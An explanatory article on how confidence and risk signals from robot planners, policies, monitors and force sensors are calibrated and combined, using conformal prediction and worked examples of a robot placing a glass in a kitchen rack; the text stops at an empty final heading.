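# Calibrated risk and confidence signals in robot systems: what they mean together and when they should trigger intervention

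## The parts of a robot system and the risk and confidence signals they produce

A robot that uses learned models to handle objects usually runs several programs at once, and many of them output numbers, or signals, that people read as confidence or risk. Confidence is the probability that something is right or will succeed. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Engineers use these signals to decide when a robot may continue alone and when it should ask a question, stop or give up control. Because the signals come from components with different jobs, the same number can refer to different events. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, warns against treating the signals as interchangeable.

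In an invented example, a robot arm is at a kitchen counter, and a wet drinking glass stands by the sink. A person chopping vegetables half a metre away tells the robot to put the glass on the rack. The kitchen has two racks, a drying rack beside the sink and the top rack of an open dishwasher. Real robots already do this kind of work. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a post by the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a robot that picks up a glass with one hand, turns it and places it with the other, in racks that leave only about a centimetre for error.

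### The planner

The planner turns the instruction into a sequence of steps: reach for the glass, grasp it, carry it to the rack, let go. It is often a language model, now usually one that also takes in images. A recent example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans tasks of several steps while a separate model controls the robot's movements (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

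Planners can be slow, because the plan for the glass needs revising when a step ends or the scene changes, and a short delay at that point does little harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots dependable, also allows high-level reasoning in general to be slow, but says that braking and collision response need predictable timing. Some planners still run fairly often. The one in *NebulaVLA* (2026) runs about ten times a second, and the controller below it runs about twenty times.

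The planner's signal is typically a score for each candidate plan. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) obtains these scores by giving the language model a multiple-choice question. The model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E for anything not on the list. The model then has to pick a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score. The method scores letters instead of whole sentences because a language model's probability for a sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length. A wordy description of the right step could therefore score below a terse description of the wrong one.

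For the glass, the scores might be 0.9 for the drying rack and 0.07 for the dishwasher, with the rest spread over the other options. The 0.9 represents the probability that the person meant the drying rack. It doesn't measure whether the arm can get a wet glass there without breaking it. It also isn't a reliable probability yet, since Ren and colleagues treat the raw scores as uncalibrated and use separate test cases to decide how low an option must score before the robot can ignore it. If more than one option remains, the robot asks. A mistake would be more serious in their own kitchen example, where someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and one of the bowls on the counter is metal.

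### The policy

The policy turns observations into motor commands. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers usually build them from models that already handle images and text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* presents a single VLA for robots ranging from tabletop machines to full humanoids.

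A policy runs much faster than a planner needs to. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a test of how well VLAs cope with changes in robot hardware, distinguishes how often the arm receives a command from how often the policy's neural network runs. At 20 commands a second, the arm receives one every 50 milliseconds, but the network may run far less often because it produces commands in batches. For the VLA OpenVLA-OFT, a batch holds eight commands, so the network takes in a new observation only every 400 milliseconds. In that time, a hand reaching across the counter at half a metre per second moves 20 centimetres. Any confidence the policy reported at the start of the batch was based on the hand's earlier position.

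Designers have several ways around this. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), a robot must react to contact and moving objects 20 to 50 times a second. Its system reuses the output of its large, slow model between steps, so only a lighter part has to run at that rate. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a further split, in which a slow layer handles language and goals, a policy sets joint positions 200 times a second, and a third network handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

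Some VLAs express a movement in tokens, the same units a language model uses to produce text. One token may represent the rotation of the wrist and another the opening of the gripper. For each token, the model assigns probabilities to the possible values, and the robot carries out the most probable one. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens and uses the result as the policy's confidence.

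They acknowledge that training fits the token probabilities to the next action, whereas people want the probability that the task will succeed. The two often rise and fall together, since a policy in familiar surroundings tends both to have an obvious next move and to finish the task. But they can also differ. If the glass has begun to slip in the gripper while the next move, five centimetres towards the rack, is the same as in every demonstration, the token probabilities may stay at 0.9 until the glass hits the floor. If there are two equally good ways around the tap, each gets about half the probability, so the signal drops even though nothing is wrong.

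Other VLAs generate continuous motion, so they have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (2026) instead scores how well the model's internal features match those from successful demonstrations, then uses recorded successes and failures to convert the score into a probability of task success. This probability is closer to what a person at the counter would want to know, and the method works with both kinds of policy.

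### The monitor

A monitor tracks execution and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. Its signal is often an anomaly score, which measures how far the current attempt departs from normal ones. Different monitors detect different kinds of departure. Kim and colleagues list, among others, methods that detect unfamiliar camera images and methods that detect inconsistencies between a policy's successive commands.

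An anomaly score usually has no natural scale, so a reading of 3.7 is meaningful only in comparison with scores from earlier rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a real or simulated robot. If successful attempts at placing the glass rarely scored above 2, then 3.7 is a reason to worry, but it isn't a probability.

The planner's model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can also monitor a task's progress. Hansen and Xu tested this by having it sort video frames into five bands, from just begun to nearly finished, and it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. On a related test, finding the moment when a key event happens in a video, it scored 91.3%, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That seems good enough to confirm that the glass is standing on the rack before the next step begins, but the timing error is too large for catching a falling glass, which reaches the floor from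 a 90-centimetre counter in a little over 0.4 seconds.

A monitor needs a deadline as well as a threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that designers specify both for every condition they monitor, along with the underlying assumption, how often the signal updates, the response, and who has the authority to resolve the event. For a slipping glass, the assumption might be that the grip is firm, with fingertip readings taken a hundred times a second. If slip reached a set amount, an alarm would trigger and the robot would have 50 milliseconds to tighten its grip, without needing human approval. If the robot was unsure which rack the person meant, the deadline could be half a minute, and that person would have the authority to resolve the question.

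### Contact sensing

Cameras give little information about how hard two objects press against each other, and even less when the gripper hides the point of contact. Force and touch sensors provide that information. The sensors in the fingertips of Figure's robots detect forces as small as about 0.03 newtons, the weight of three grams, which the company compares to feeling a paperclip.

Force sensors measure a physical quantity at the present moment, without anyone having to estimate a probability. Forty newtons is roughly the force a four-kilogram weight exerts on a table. What a reading implies depends on what the arm is touching. Forty newtons against the frame of the dishwasher may do no damage, but the same force with the rim of the glass caught under a wire will probably break the glass. Some experimenters set a fixed limit, as in a set-up that Kim and colleagues describe, where a trial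 counts as failed once the force exceeds 30 newtons for three steps in a row.

A robot arm has to respond to dangerous contact quickly and locally. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the arm should limit its force, withdraw or stop without waiting for high-level reasoning, and the model in charge of the task should not be able to override that protection directly. This applies even when the planner's confidence is high.

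### Intervention

An intervention is any departure from autonomous execution. The robot can stop or ask a question, such as which rack to use. A backup controller can override the policy, or a person can take over in response to a takeover request. A takeover request is the yes-or-no result of applying a rule to one or more of the other signals, so unlike them, it doesn't measure anything itself.

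A handover request depends on a person, and people are too slow to respond to most contact events. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* reserves human judgement for ambiguity, authorisation and choices that leave enough time to think. Even then, an alarm such as "Take over now" is not enough, because it doesn't tell the person at the counter that the glass is slipping. The survey recommends that a handover convey the robot's current state and task, the hazard, the system's limitations, the actions available and the time remaining.

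Stopping is usually safe for an empty arm, but an arm that freezes while holding a slipping glass above someone's hands makes things worse. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the same ability as a safe stop when someone comes too close. At the shared counter, the person chopping vegetables is always close, so if "nearby" means half a metre, the robot never gets the glass to the rack. Parada also introduces a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model asks for human help when it is uncertain. In the case of the two racks, asking for help is more useful than stopping.

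### What 0.9, 0.9 and 40 newtons refer to

As the arm lowers the glass, the planner's score for the drying rack is 0.9, the policy's confidence is 0.9, and the force sensor reads 40 newtons.

The policy could deliver the glass undamaged to the drying rack when the person meant the dishwasher, or the glass could break even though the planner chose the right destination. The planner's score concerns what the person wanted, while the policy's score concerns the next movement or, after suitable conversion, the outcome of the whole attempt. Averaging the two gives 0.9 again, but that average is not the probability of any specific event. The 40-newton reading concerns what is happening at the rim of the glass and is much more recent than either score. The planner may have produced its score ten seconds earlier, before the arm moved.

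Each 0.9 can also be miscalibrated. A signal is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In Zollo and Zemel's version, a robot that reports 80% confidence on a set of trials should succeed in 80% of them. The records needed to check this differ by component. Checking the planner requires asking people which rack they meant, and checking the policy requires counting how often it succeeds with the glasses.

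Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how consistently a signal assigns higher risk, or lower confidence, to failures than to successes. If 70 of 100 rollouts with the glass succeed, a policy that reports a confidence of 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated over that set, but its confidence can't be used to choose which attempts to interrupt. Another policy reports 0.95 on each of the 70 successes and 0.90 on each of the 30 failures. Its discrimination is perfect, and a cut-off at 0.92 would catch every failure. But it is poorly calibrated, because a confidence of 0.90 means that about 27 of those 30 attempts should have succeeded, and none did.

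None of these signals measures how severe a failure would be. A success confidence of 0.9 doesn't specify what happens in the other tenth of cases. Suppose the arm has a one in ten chance of setting the glass down crooked and a one in a thousand chance of breaking it against the person's hand. The crooked glass is a hundred times more likely, but most people would still consider the cut hand the greater risk. An engineer who sets the same confidence threshold for both is treating them as equally serious, perhaps without realizing it.

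Anyone who uses these signals to stop a robot or alert a person therefore has to determine whether each signal is calibrated, whether the signals have compatible meanings so that readings from different components can be compared, and when the signals should make the robot continue, ask, stop or hand over control.

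## What it means for one signal to be calibrated

Before the arm moves, the policy reports a confidence C between 0 and 1. When the attempt is over, someone records Y, which is 1 if the glass stands undamaged on the rack and 0 otherwise. The signal is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

for every value c that the policy reports. The vertical bar means "given that".

A policy produces many numbers during a rollout, and calibration is a property of each one separately. Zollo and Zemel mostly use the confidence from before the first action, because an early warning is especially useful when a mistake would be serious. Confidence averaged over the whole rollout is a different signal, and it may be miscalibrated even if the confidence before the first action is calibrated.

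The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, pointed out that a forecaster could be calibrated just by quoting the long-run frequency of rain every day.

### Measuring the error

Few rollouts will have a confidence of exactly 0.83, so engineers usually group rollouts with similar confidence into bins. They find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of rollouts in its bin. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE).

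*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied this measure, taken from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, to image and text classifiers. A 110-layer network was more accurate than a 5-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The 5-layer network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Part of the paper's explanation is that a large network soon classifies almost all its training examples correctly, after which training can improve its training score only by raising its confidence.

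Suppose a policy outputs a confidence of 0.9 on 100 rollouts, of which 70 succeed, and 0.6 on another 100, of which 60 succeed. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.20 and 0, and each bin holds half the rollouts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. A constant confidence of 0.65 would have an ECE of zero, because 130 of the 200 rollouts succeed, but it couldn't show which rollouts are more likely to succeed.

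The table applies three other measures to the original signal, the constant, and a corrected signal that reports 0.7 where the original reported 0.9.

| Signal, on the same 200 rollouts | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 | 0.55 |
| always 0.65 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.647 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 | 0.55 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. With this one, they get the best expected score by giving their honest probability. (The original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version used here.)

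Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the signal gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it is lowest on average when the signal reports the true probability, but it penalizes confident failures much more heavily. A failed rollout with a confidence of 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the log-loss total. At 0.999, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the log loss rises to 6.9. Log loss therefore suits an engineer who worries most about confident failures, though a single mislabelled rollout can distort the average.

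AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. *FailureSpot* (2026), a study of failure detection for VLAs, points out that AUROC needs no threshold. AUROC also does not depend on the scale of the confidences, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged.

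The constant has a better Brier score than the original signal, because the penalty for reporting 0.9 when the true rate is 0.7 outweighs the benefit of the signal's weak ranking. The corrected signal scores only slightly better than the constant, because an AUROC of 0.55 is close to chance.

ECE is also noisy when it is computed from few rollouts, as it usually is on physical robots. If a bin holds 20 rollouts and the true success rate is 80%, the observed rate will typically be off by about nine percentage points by chance. A small or moderate ECE from 50 rollouts is therefore only weak evidence of whether the signal is calibrated.

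Even with plenty of data, a signal can be calibrated on average but wrong for particular kinds of object. Suppose the policy reports 0.8 for every cup and every glass, and it attempts equally many of each. It succeeds on 95% of cups and 65% of glasses. Overall, 80% of attempts succeed, so the signal is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But the chance of failure on a glass is 35%, not the 20% implied by the signal.

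### Recalibration and its limits

If a signal is wrong in a consistent way, engineers can correct it without retraining the policy. Platt scaling replaces the raw score z with σ(az + b), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Engineers choose a and b to minimize log loss on a separate set of rollouts. In the 200-rollout example, with z as the logarithm of the odds, a = 0.25 and b = 0.31 lower 0.9 to 0.7 and leave 0.6 unchanged.

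Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, β. It raises the probability of each option to the power β and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, a planner's scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for two racks become 0.75 and 0.25. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the method back to the statistician Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether forecasts were calibrated. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. A single number is hard to overfit, but it can't correct every pattern of miscalibration. In the 200-rollout example, the β that lowers 0.9 to 0.7 also lowers the 0.6, which was already right, to 0.54.

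A small calibration set can make calibration worse. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the planner happens to answer every calibration question correctly, the fitting procedure pushes β towards infinity and every later answer gets a confidence near 100%. One remedy they give is to cap β at 1, so that the correction can never raise the planner's confidence.

Neither method adds information. Platt scaling with a positive a keeps the rollouts in the same order, which is why the AUROC in the table is 0.55 both before and after the correction. Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first, so a planner that ranks the wrong rack highest will still rank it highest, but with a lower score. The two methods also can't separate the cups from the glasses, because both objects have an input of 0.8 and therefore get the same output. Fixing that takes a separate correction for each kind of object,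 or a signal that already depends on the object.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

A monitor's anomaly score of 3.7 isn't a probability, and engineers may have too few recorded failures to turn it into one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, offers another way to use it. It sets a threshold that successful rollouts will rarely exceed. For a false-alarm target of 5%, the procedure is as follows:

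1. Run the finished monitor on 99 successful rollouts that played no part in building it, and keep one score for each, such as the highest score it reached.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.95, rounding up if necessary. The result is 95, so the 95th smallest score becomes the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new rollout exceeds that score.

This works because if nothing sets a new successful rollout apart from the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in places 96 to 100, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

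The assumption that "nothing sets it apart" is called exchangeability. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) defines it as every ordering of the cases being equally likely, which is a weaker condition than independent draws from a single distribution. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the score is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that it would hold even if the score were random noise. A monitor that produced random numbers would flag 5% of successes, as guaranteed, but also only 5% of failures.

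The "+ 1" in step 3 matters when there are few rollouts. With 18 or fewer, the rule requires a score beyond the largest one available, so no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) set the threshold for a monitor on a physical robot at the 95th percentile of 10 successful rollouts, which can't support a bound below one in eleven, or about 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the "+ 1" and accordingly describes its error level as approximate.

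The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 rollouts the engineer could have collected. Any particular set gives a threshold somewhat too high or too low. The engineer's actual false-alarm rate will lie between about 2% and 9% nine times out of ten, calculated from a formula for this spread by Angelopoulos and Bates. They suggest around 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which are easy to collect in simulation but much harder on a real arm.

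The false alarms may also fall unevenly. If glasses make up a tenth of the successful rollouts, the monitor could flag half of the rollouts with glasses and none with cups, and still meet the 5% target. A separate threshold for each kind of object fixes this, provided each kind has enough rollouts. However, Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no finite dataset can give every individual situation its own guarantee without making the prediction regions too wide to be useful. They instead group situations by what the robot's camera sees and how the robot is moving, so that icy ground, for instance, can have a different threshold from dry ground.

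### How many alarms are true

A 5% false-alarm rate means that 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm. People easily misread it as meaning that 95% of alarms are true, which is usually false.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 rollouts fail. The monitor catches 18 of them, which is very good, and also flags 49 of the 980 successes, or 5%. Of the 67 alarms, 18 (27%) are true. In the other 49 cases, the robot would have placed the glass without trouble.

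The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how often the robot fails, called the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 rollouts failed, the same monitor would catch 180 of them and wrongly flag 40 successes, so 82% of its alarms would be true. If only 2 failed, the figure would be about 3.5%. A monitor tested on a difficult benchmark, where the policy often fails, will therefore look much more trustworthy there than in a kitchen where the policy nearly always succeeds. Improving the policy also makes each alarm less likely to be true, even if the monitor stays the same.

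The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of failure from 2% to 27%. Without an alarm, the probability drops to about 0.2% (2 failures in 933 rollouts). Conformal prediction doesn't provide the 27% or the 0.2%, because the calibration set contained only successes. It can't be used to estimate how many failures the monitor will catch or how common failures are. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* acknowledges that its monitor has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and that such a guarantee would require recorded failures as well as successes.

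### Conformal risk control

So far every false alarm has counted the same, and so has every failure. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to losses of different sizes, provided that the loss has a known maximum and never increases when the setting is more cautious.

Say the robot asks for help whenever its confidence is below a threshold λ. Breaking a glass costs 1, setting it down crooked costs 0.1, and asking costs nothing. The engineer wants an average loss of at most 0.05 and has 99 recorded rollouts, this time with failures among them. The rule is to choose the lowest λ for which

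(total loss on the 99 rollouts + 1) / (99 + 1) ≤ 0.05.

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible outcome on the next rollout. The total therefore has to be 4 or less, for example two broken glasses and twenty crooked ones. If the next rollout is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its expected loss is at most 0.05. The calculation accounts for severity only through the losses that the engineer picked, and a bound of 0.05 would also allow the robot to set down half of all glasses crooked if it broke none.

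The average covers all rollouts, including those where the robot asked. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (Iqbal and Kumar, 2026) explains what this leaves out. Iqbal and Kumar simulated damaged walking robots that had to choose a route or decline the mission. Their target was for the robot to choose a route it couldn't reliably complete on at most 5% of all missions offered. They state that this doesn't limit falls, failed missions or the share of errors among the routes the robot accepts. A robot that declined 90 missions out of 100 and chose badly on 5 of the other 10 would meet the target despite being wrong half the time it moved. A robot that declined every mission would also meet it, so they counted declined missions too. At the same 5% target, a four-legged robot declined about 32% of missions when its learned model only recommended a route, but 7–8% when the model predicted how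 each route would turn out.

An engineer might prefer to bound the error rate among accepted cases directly, but more caution can raise this rate. If the robot acts ten times and fails once, its error rate is 10%, and a stricter threshold that rules out one of the successes raises it to 11%. The 2022 guarantee doesn't cover losses that can rise with caution, and the method can then miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides a bound for this case by adding a margin that depends on how far removing a single calibration case moves the chosen threshold. The margin should be small if the confidence ranks cases reasonably well.

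### Checking many times in one rollout

Most monitors check the scene many times during a rollout, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 20 checks had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful rollouts would trigger at least one. Neighbouring readings are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Repeated testing causes the same problem outside robotics. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and applied an ordinary 5% test after every ten respondents, which severely inflated the rate of false findings.

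*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives two remedies that apply equally well to robots. The first is to divide the 5% among the checks, so that each of 20 checks gets 0.25%. Under the conformal rule, a finite threshold then requires at least 399 successful rollouts. The second is to keep only the highest score from each calibration rollout, as in step 1 above. The 5% then applies to the whole rollout, however many checks it contains, and 99 rollouts are enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also sets its thresholds from each rollout's highest score.

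A single threshold for the whole rollout can miss abnormal behavior. Suppose the score always jumps when the gripper touches the glass. The threshold has to be above that jump, so a smaller but abnormal rise during the approach goes unnoticed. Several robot monitors therefore let the threshold vary with time. In *Foresight* (2026), the threshold at time t is μ(t) + q·σ(t), where μ(t) is the average score of successful rollouts at that time and σ(t) reflects how much their scores normally vary. To find q, the method takes each calibration rollout's largest deviation from the average, measured in units of σ(t), and picks a high quantile of those values. Because q is based on each rollout's largest deviation, the false-alarm target still applies to the whole rollout. For an exact guarantee, the average and q should come from separate sets of rollouts, so that the rollouts used to find q, like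 a new rollout, have no influence on the average.

A monitor can also accumulate evidence during the rollout. It starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a factor that is large when the reading looks abnormal but averages no more than 1 when the robot is working normally. The value then behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game, who starts with one coin and has at most a 5% chance of ever holding twenty. This result, Ville's inequality, lets *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) check a robot controller at every step and raise the alarm the first time the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a target false-alarm rate α of 5%. *CURA* (2026) tried a version on software agents with a 10% target and measured a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. That version raised alarms earlier than the main method but caught fewer failures.

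### When conditions change

All of these guarantees depend on new rollouts resembling the calibration rollouts, and in robotics they often don't. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, different operators and changing surroundings as reasons why conformal guarantees don't strictly hold in deployment. It adds that robot readings are correlated over time, so successive readings shouldn't be treated as exchangeable. New tasks are also a problem. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that its false-alarm guarantee assumes exchangeability, but it tests its monitor on tasks that were absent from the calibration data, which it describes as standard practice.

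Recalibrated probabilities can also become miscalibrated when the mix of objects changes. If the robot whose signal reports 0.8 for both cups and glasses moves to a household where four out of five objects are glasses, the signal still reports 0.8, but the success rate falls to 71%, even though the policy handles each kind of object as well as before.

If the engineer knows how the mix has changed, they can correct for this by weighting the calibration rollouts. The calibration set was half glasses and the new household is 80% glasses, so each glass rollout counts 1.6 times and each cup rollout 0.4 times. Using these weights to set a conformal threshold restores the original guarantee if glasses behave as they did before, but not if the new glasses are thinner, for example.

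For gradual drift, Angelopoulos and Bates describe giving recent rollouts more weight or dropping old ones. The false-alarm bound then loosens by an amount that depends on how much the remaining rollouts differ from today's, and nobody knows that difference exactly. Dropping old data also shrinks the calibration set, so the spread between 2% and 9% returns or widens.

Adaptive conformal methods, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjust the threshold as results come in. A false alarm raises it, and a success without an alarm lowers it slightly. Over a long run, the false-alarm rate approaches the target even if conditions change. Marques and Berenson object that such guarantees hold only in the long run and aren't specific to the situation, so they offer little assurance about the next glass. These methods also need to know how each rollout would have ended, but if the robot stops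 at every alarm, nobody learns which alarms were false.

Methods designed for continuous checking have the same problem. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through detectors with a formal guarantee limiting how often they raise false alarms. The detectors went off in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried. The paper concludes that switching detectors doesn't solve the problem when the data violate the assumption behind the guarantee. It recommends reporting the number of alarms on clean data alongside any such guarantee. For the dishwashing robot, that would mean running some ordinary placements in the kitchen where it will work and counting the monitor's alarms.

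## Giving signals from different components a shared meaning

Kim and colleagues argue that a checked constraint violation, a calibrated alarm and a human correction are not interchangeable evidence. At the kitchen counter, all three could occur within a second as the arm carries the glass, even if every component has passed its calibration check: a geometric check finds the robot's elbow inside the space set aside for the person, the monitor's score crosses its threshold, and the person says "not there".

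The geometric check proves that the arm broke a rule, provided the robot's map of the counter is accurate. The alarm gives only statistical evidence, raising the probability of failure from 2% to 27% in the earlier example with 1,000 rollouts. The person's words show that they objected, though perhaps to the speed rather than the rack. Silence wouldn't have shown approval, since the person might have been watching the knife.

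Kim and colleagues find that a systematic mapping from such evidence to interventions is missing. Doubt about the instruction may justify asking a question, but not necessarily overriding the motors. A calibrated failure alarm may justify stopping, backing up or handing over control, but it doesn't show whether the robot needs a new plan or only a firmer grip.

### What a signal has to specify

A rule that links signals to responses needs signals with definite meanings. Nobody can check whether a number is calibrated until its designer has fixed five things, which fit into one conditional probability:

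P_D(E happens between t and t + h | I_t, π)

E is the event, and h is the length of the time window, which starts at the present moment t. I_t is the information that the component has used so far. D is the population of cases in which someone will count how often E happens. The last item, π, is the continuation assumption, which covers what the robot and the people around it do after t. For the glass, the designers might fill in the formula like this:

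| Component | Event (E) | Window (h) | Information (I_t) | Population (D) | Continuation (π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | the person meant the drying rack | none, since the answer is already fixed | the instruction and one image | instructions people give in this kitchen | the person doesn't change their mind |
| Policy | the glass ends up undamaged on the planned rack | until release, at most 30 seconds | the first image and the planned step | this arm's attempts with household glasses | the policy runs to the end and nobody steps in |
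| Monitor | the attempt fails | the rest of the attempt | all images and commands so far | attempts still running at this point | the same policy continues, with no stop or takeover |
| Contact sensing | the glass breaks | the next 0.1 seconds | the last 0.1 seconds of force readings | contacts between glasses and rack wires | the arm keeps pressing as it does now |

Before the 40-newton reading fits the last row, someone has to convert it to a probability by pressing enough glasses against rack wires to learn what fraction break at that force. The monitor's score of 3.7 needs a similar conversion.

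A risk estimate can depend heavily on the time window it covers. If a glass that is still whole has a 0.1% chance of breaking in each tenth of a second, its chance of breaking within ten seconds is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. An engineer who compares a contact signal of 0.1% with a monitor signal of 9.5% might think the monitor has detected a greater danger, when both signals describe the same hazard over different windows.

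Two calibrated signals can disagree about the same event because they use different information. Suppose half the glasses are wet, and the policy succeeds with 95% of dry glasses and 75% of wet ones. If the camera can't detect the water, a calibrated signal based on it gives a confidence of 0.85 for every glass. A calibrated signal based on fingertip sensors that can detect the water gives 0.95 for dry glasses and 0.75 for wet ones. The disagreement between these signals doesn't mean that a component is broken. If the fingertip signal also uses all the information behind the camera signal, the robot should act on the fingertip signal.

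As for the population, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties every claim about a robot's trustworthiness to a particular system configuration, range of tasks, robot body, environment and authority structure. Here, the authority structure would cover who may interrupt the robot. It belongs under the continuation assumption and is easy to forget, because a log of past attempts looks the same whether or not someone was standing by to help.

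### Interventions hide the outcome

In the table, the policy's confidence is the probability that it will succeed without intervention. After an intervention, we can't observe whether it would have succeeded on its own.

Suppose the policy reports a 0.8 chance of success on each of 100 attempts, and 80 would succeed if nobody intervened. A person takes over in 25 of the 100, 15 that would have failed and 10 that would have succeeded. The robot finishes the other 75 and succeeds in 70, or 93%, so the policy looks underconfident. An engineer who counts each takeover as a failure gets 70% and concludes that the policy is overconfident. Counting takeovers as successes, because the person did get the glass onto the rack, gives 95%. The signal was calibrated, but the engineer can tell from the log only that the success rate without intervention is between 70% and 95%.

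One remedy is to let the robot continue after some alarms, chosen at random. If it continues after a fifth of them, each of those outcomes can count five times in the average. This is reasonable when the robot is handling plastic cups over a rubber mat but unacceptable near someone's hands, so there will be the least data on the most serious failures. Engineers can also simulate the rest of an interrupted attempt, as developers of automated vehicles do when they replay takeovers.

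Another option is to change π so that the signal gives the probability that the glass reaches the rack undamaged with this person supervising. Every outcome is then observable, but the number describes the robot and the person together. If the person sees 0.95 and goes back to the vegetables, the 0.95 no longer applies, because it depended on their supervision.

### What three 0.9s add up to

Suppose the planner, the policy and a program that predicts collisions each report 0.9 on the same 100 attempts, and each is calibrated on them, so the planner picks the right rack 90 times, the policy keeps the glass intact 90 times, and the arm stays clear of the person 90 times. In how many attempts do all three happen?

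Each component has ten failures. If they all fall on the same ten attempts, 90 attempts go right. If no two failures share an attempt, 30 attempts go wrong and 70 go right. The joint success probability can therefore be anything from 0.70 to 0.90. For any number of events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the limits are

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min pᵢ.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. This is correct if the three events are independent. It is also correct, even if the events are dependent, when each probability is conditional on the earlier successes. In that case, the policy's 0.9 must be its success rate on attempts where the planner chose the right rack, and the collision program's 0.9 must be the rate on attempts where both the planner and the policy succeeded.

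Dependence between real components can raise or lower the joint probability. Steam from the sink may cloud a camera that all three use, making their failures coincide and bringing the joint probability close to 0.90. Or the planner may make most of its mistakes with cups while the policy mostly breaks glasses, so their failures seldom overlap and the probability falls towards 0.70.

Even the lower limit of 0.70 depends on each signal being calibrated on the same cases. Suppose the planner reports 0.9 on 1,000 attempts and is right on 900 of them. The policy also reports 0.9 on 200 of those attempts. All 100 of the planner's mistakes could be among those 200. The planner would then be right only half the time when both signals read 0.9. Separate calibration tests would not reveal this, so someone has to check the cases where the signals occur together.

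Long tasks widen the range. With ten steps at 0.9 each, multiplication gives 0.35, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

Combining monitors also changes the false-alarm rate. If two monitors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and the robot stops when either one goes off, it will stop during 5% to 10% of good attempts (9.75% if the false alarms are independent). Requiring both alarms lowers the rate to between 0% and 5%, but the robot then misses every failure that only one monitor detects. To keep the total at 5% when either alarm can stop the robot, the engineer can either split the 5% between the monitors or put their scores on a common scale and set one threshold for the higher score, as with repeated checks.

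### Ways to join signals

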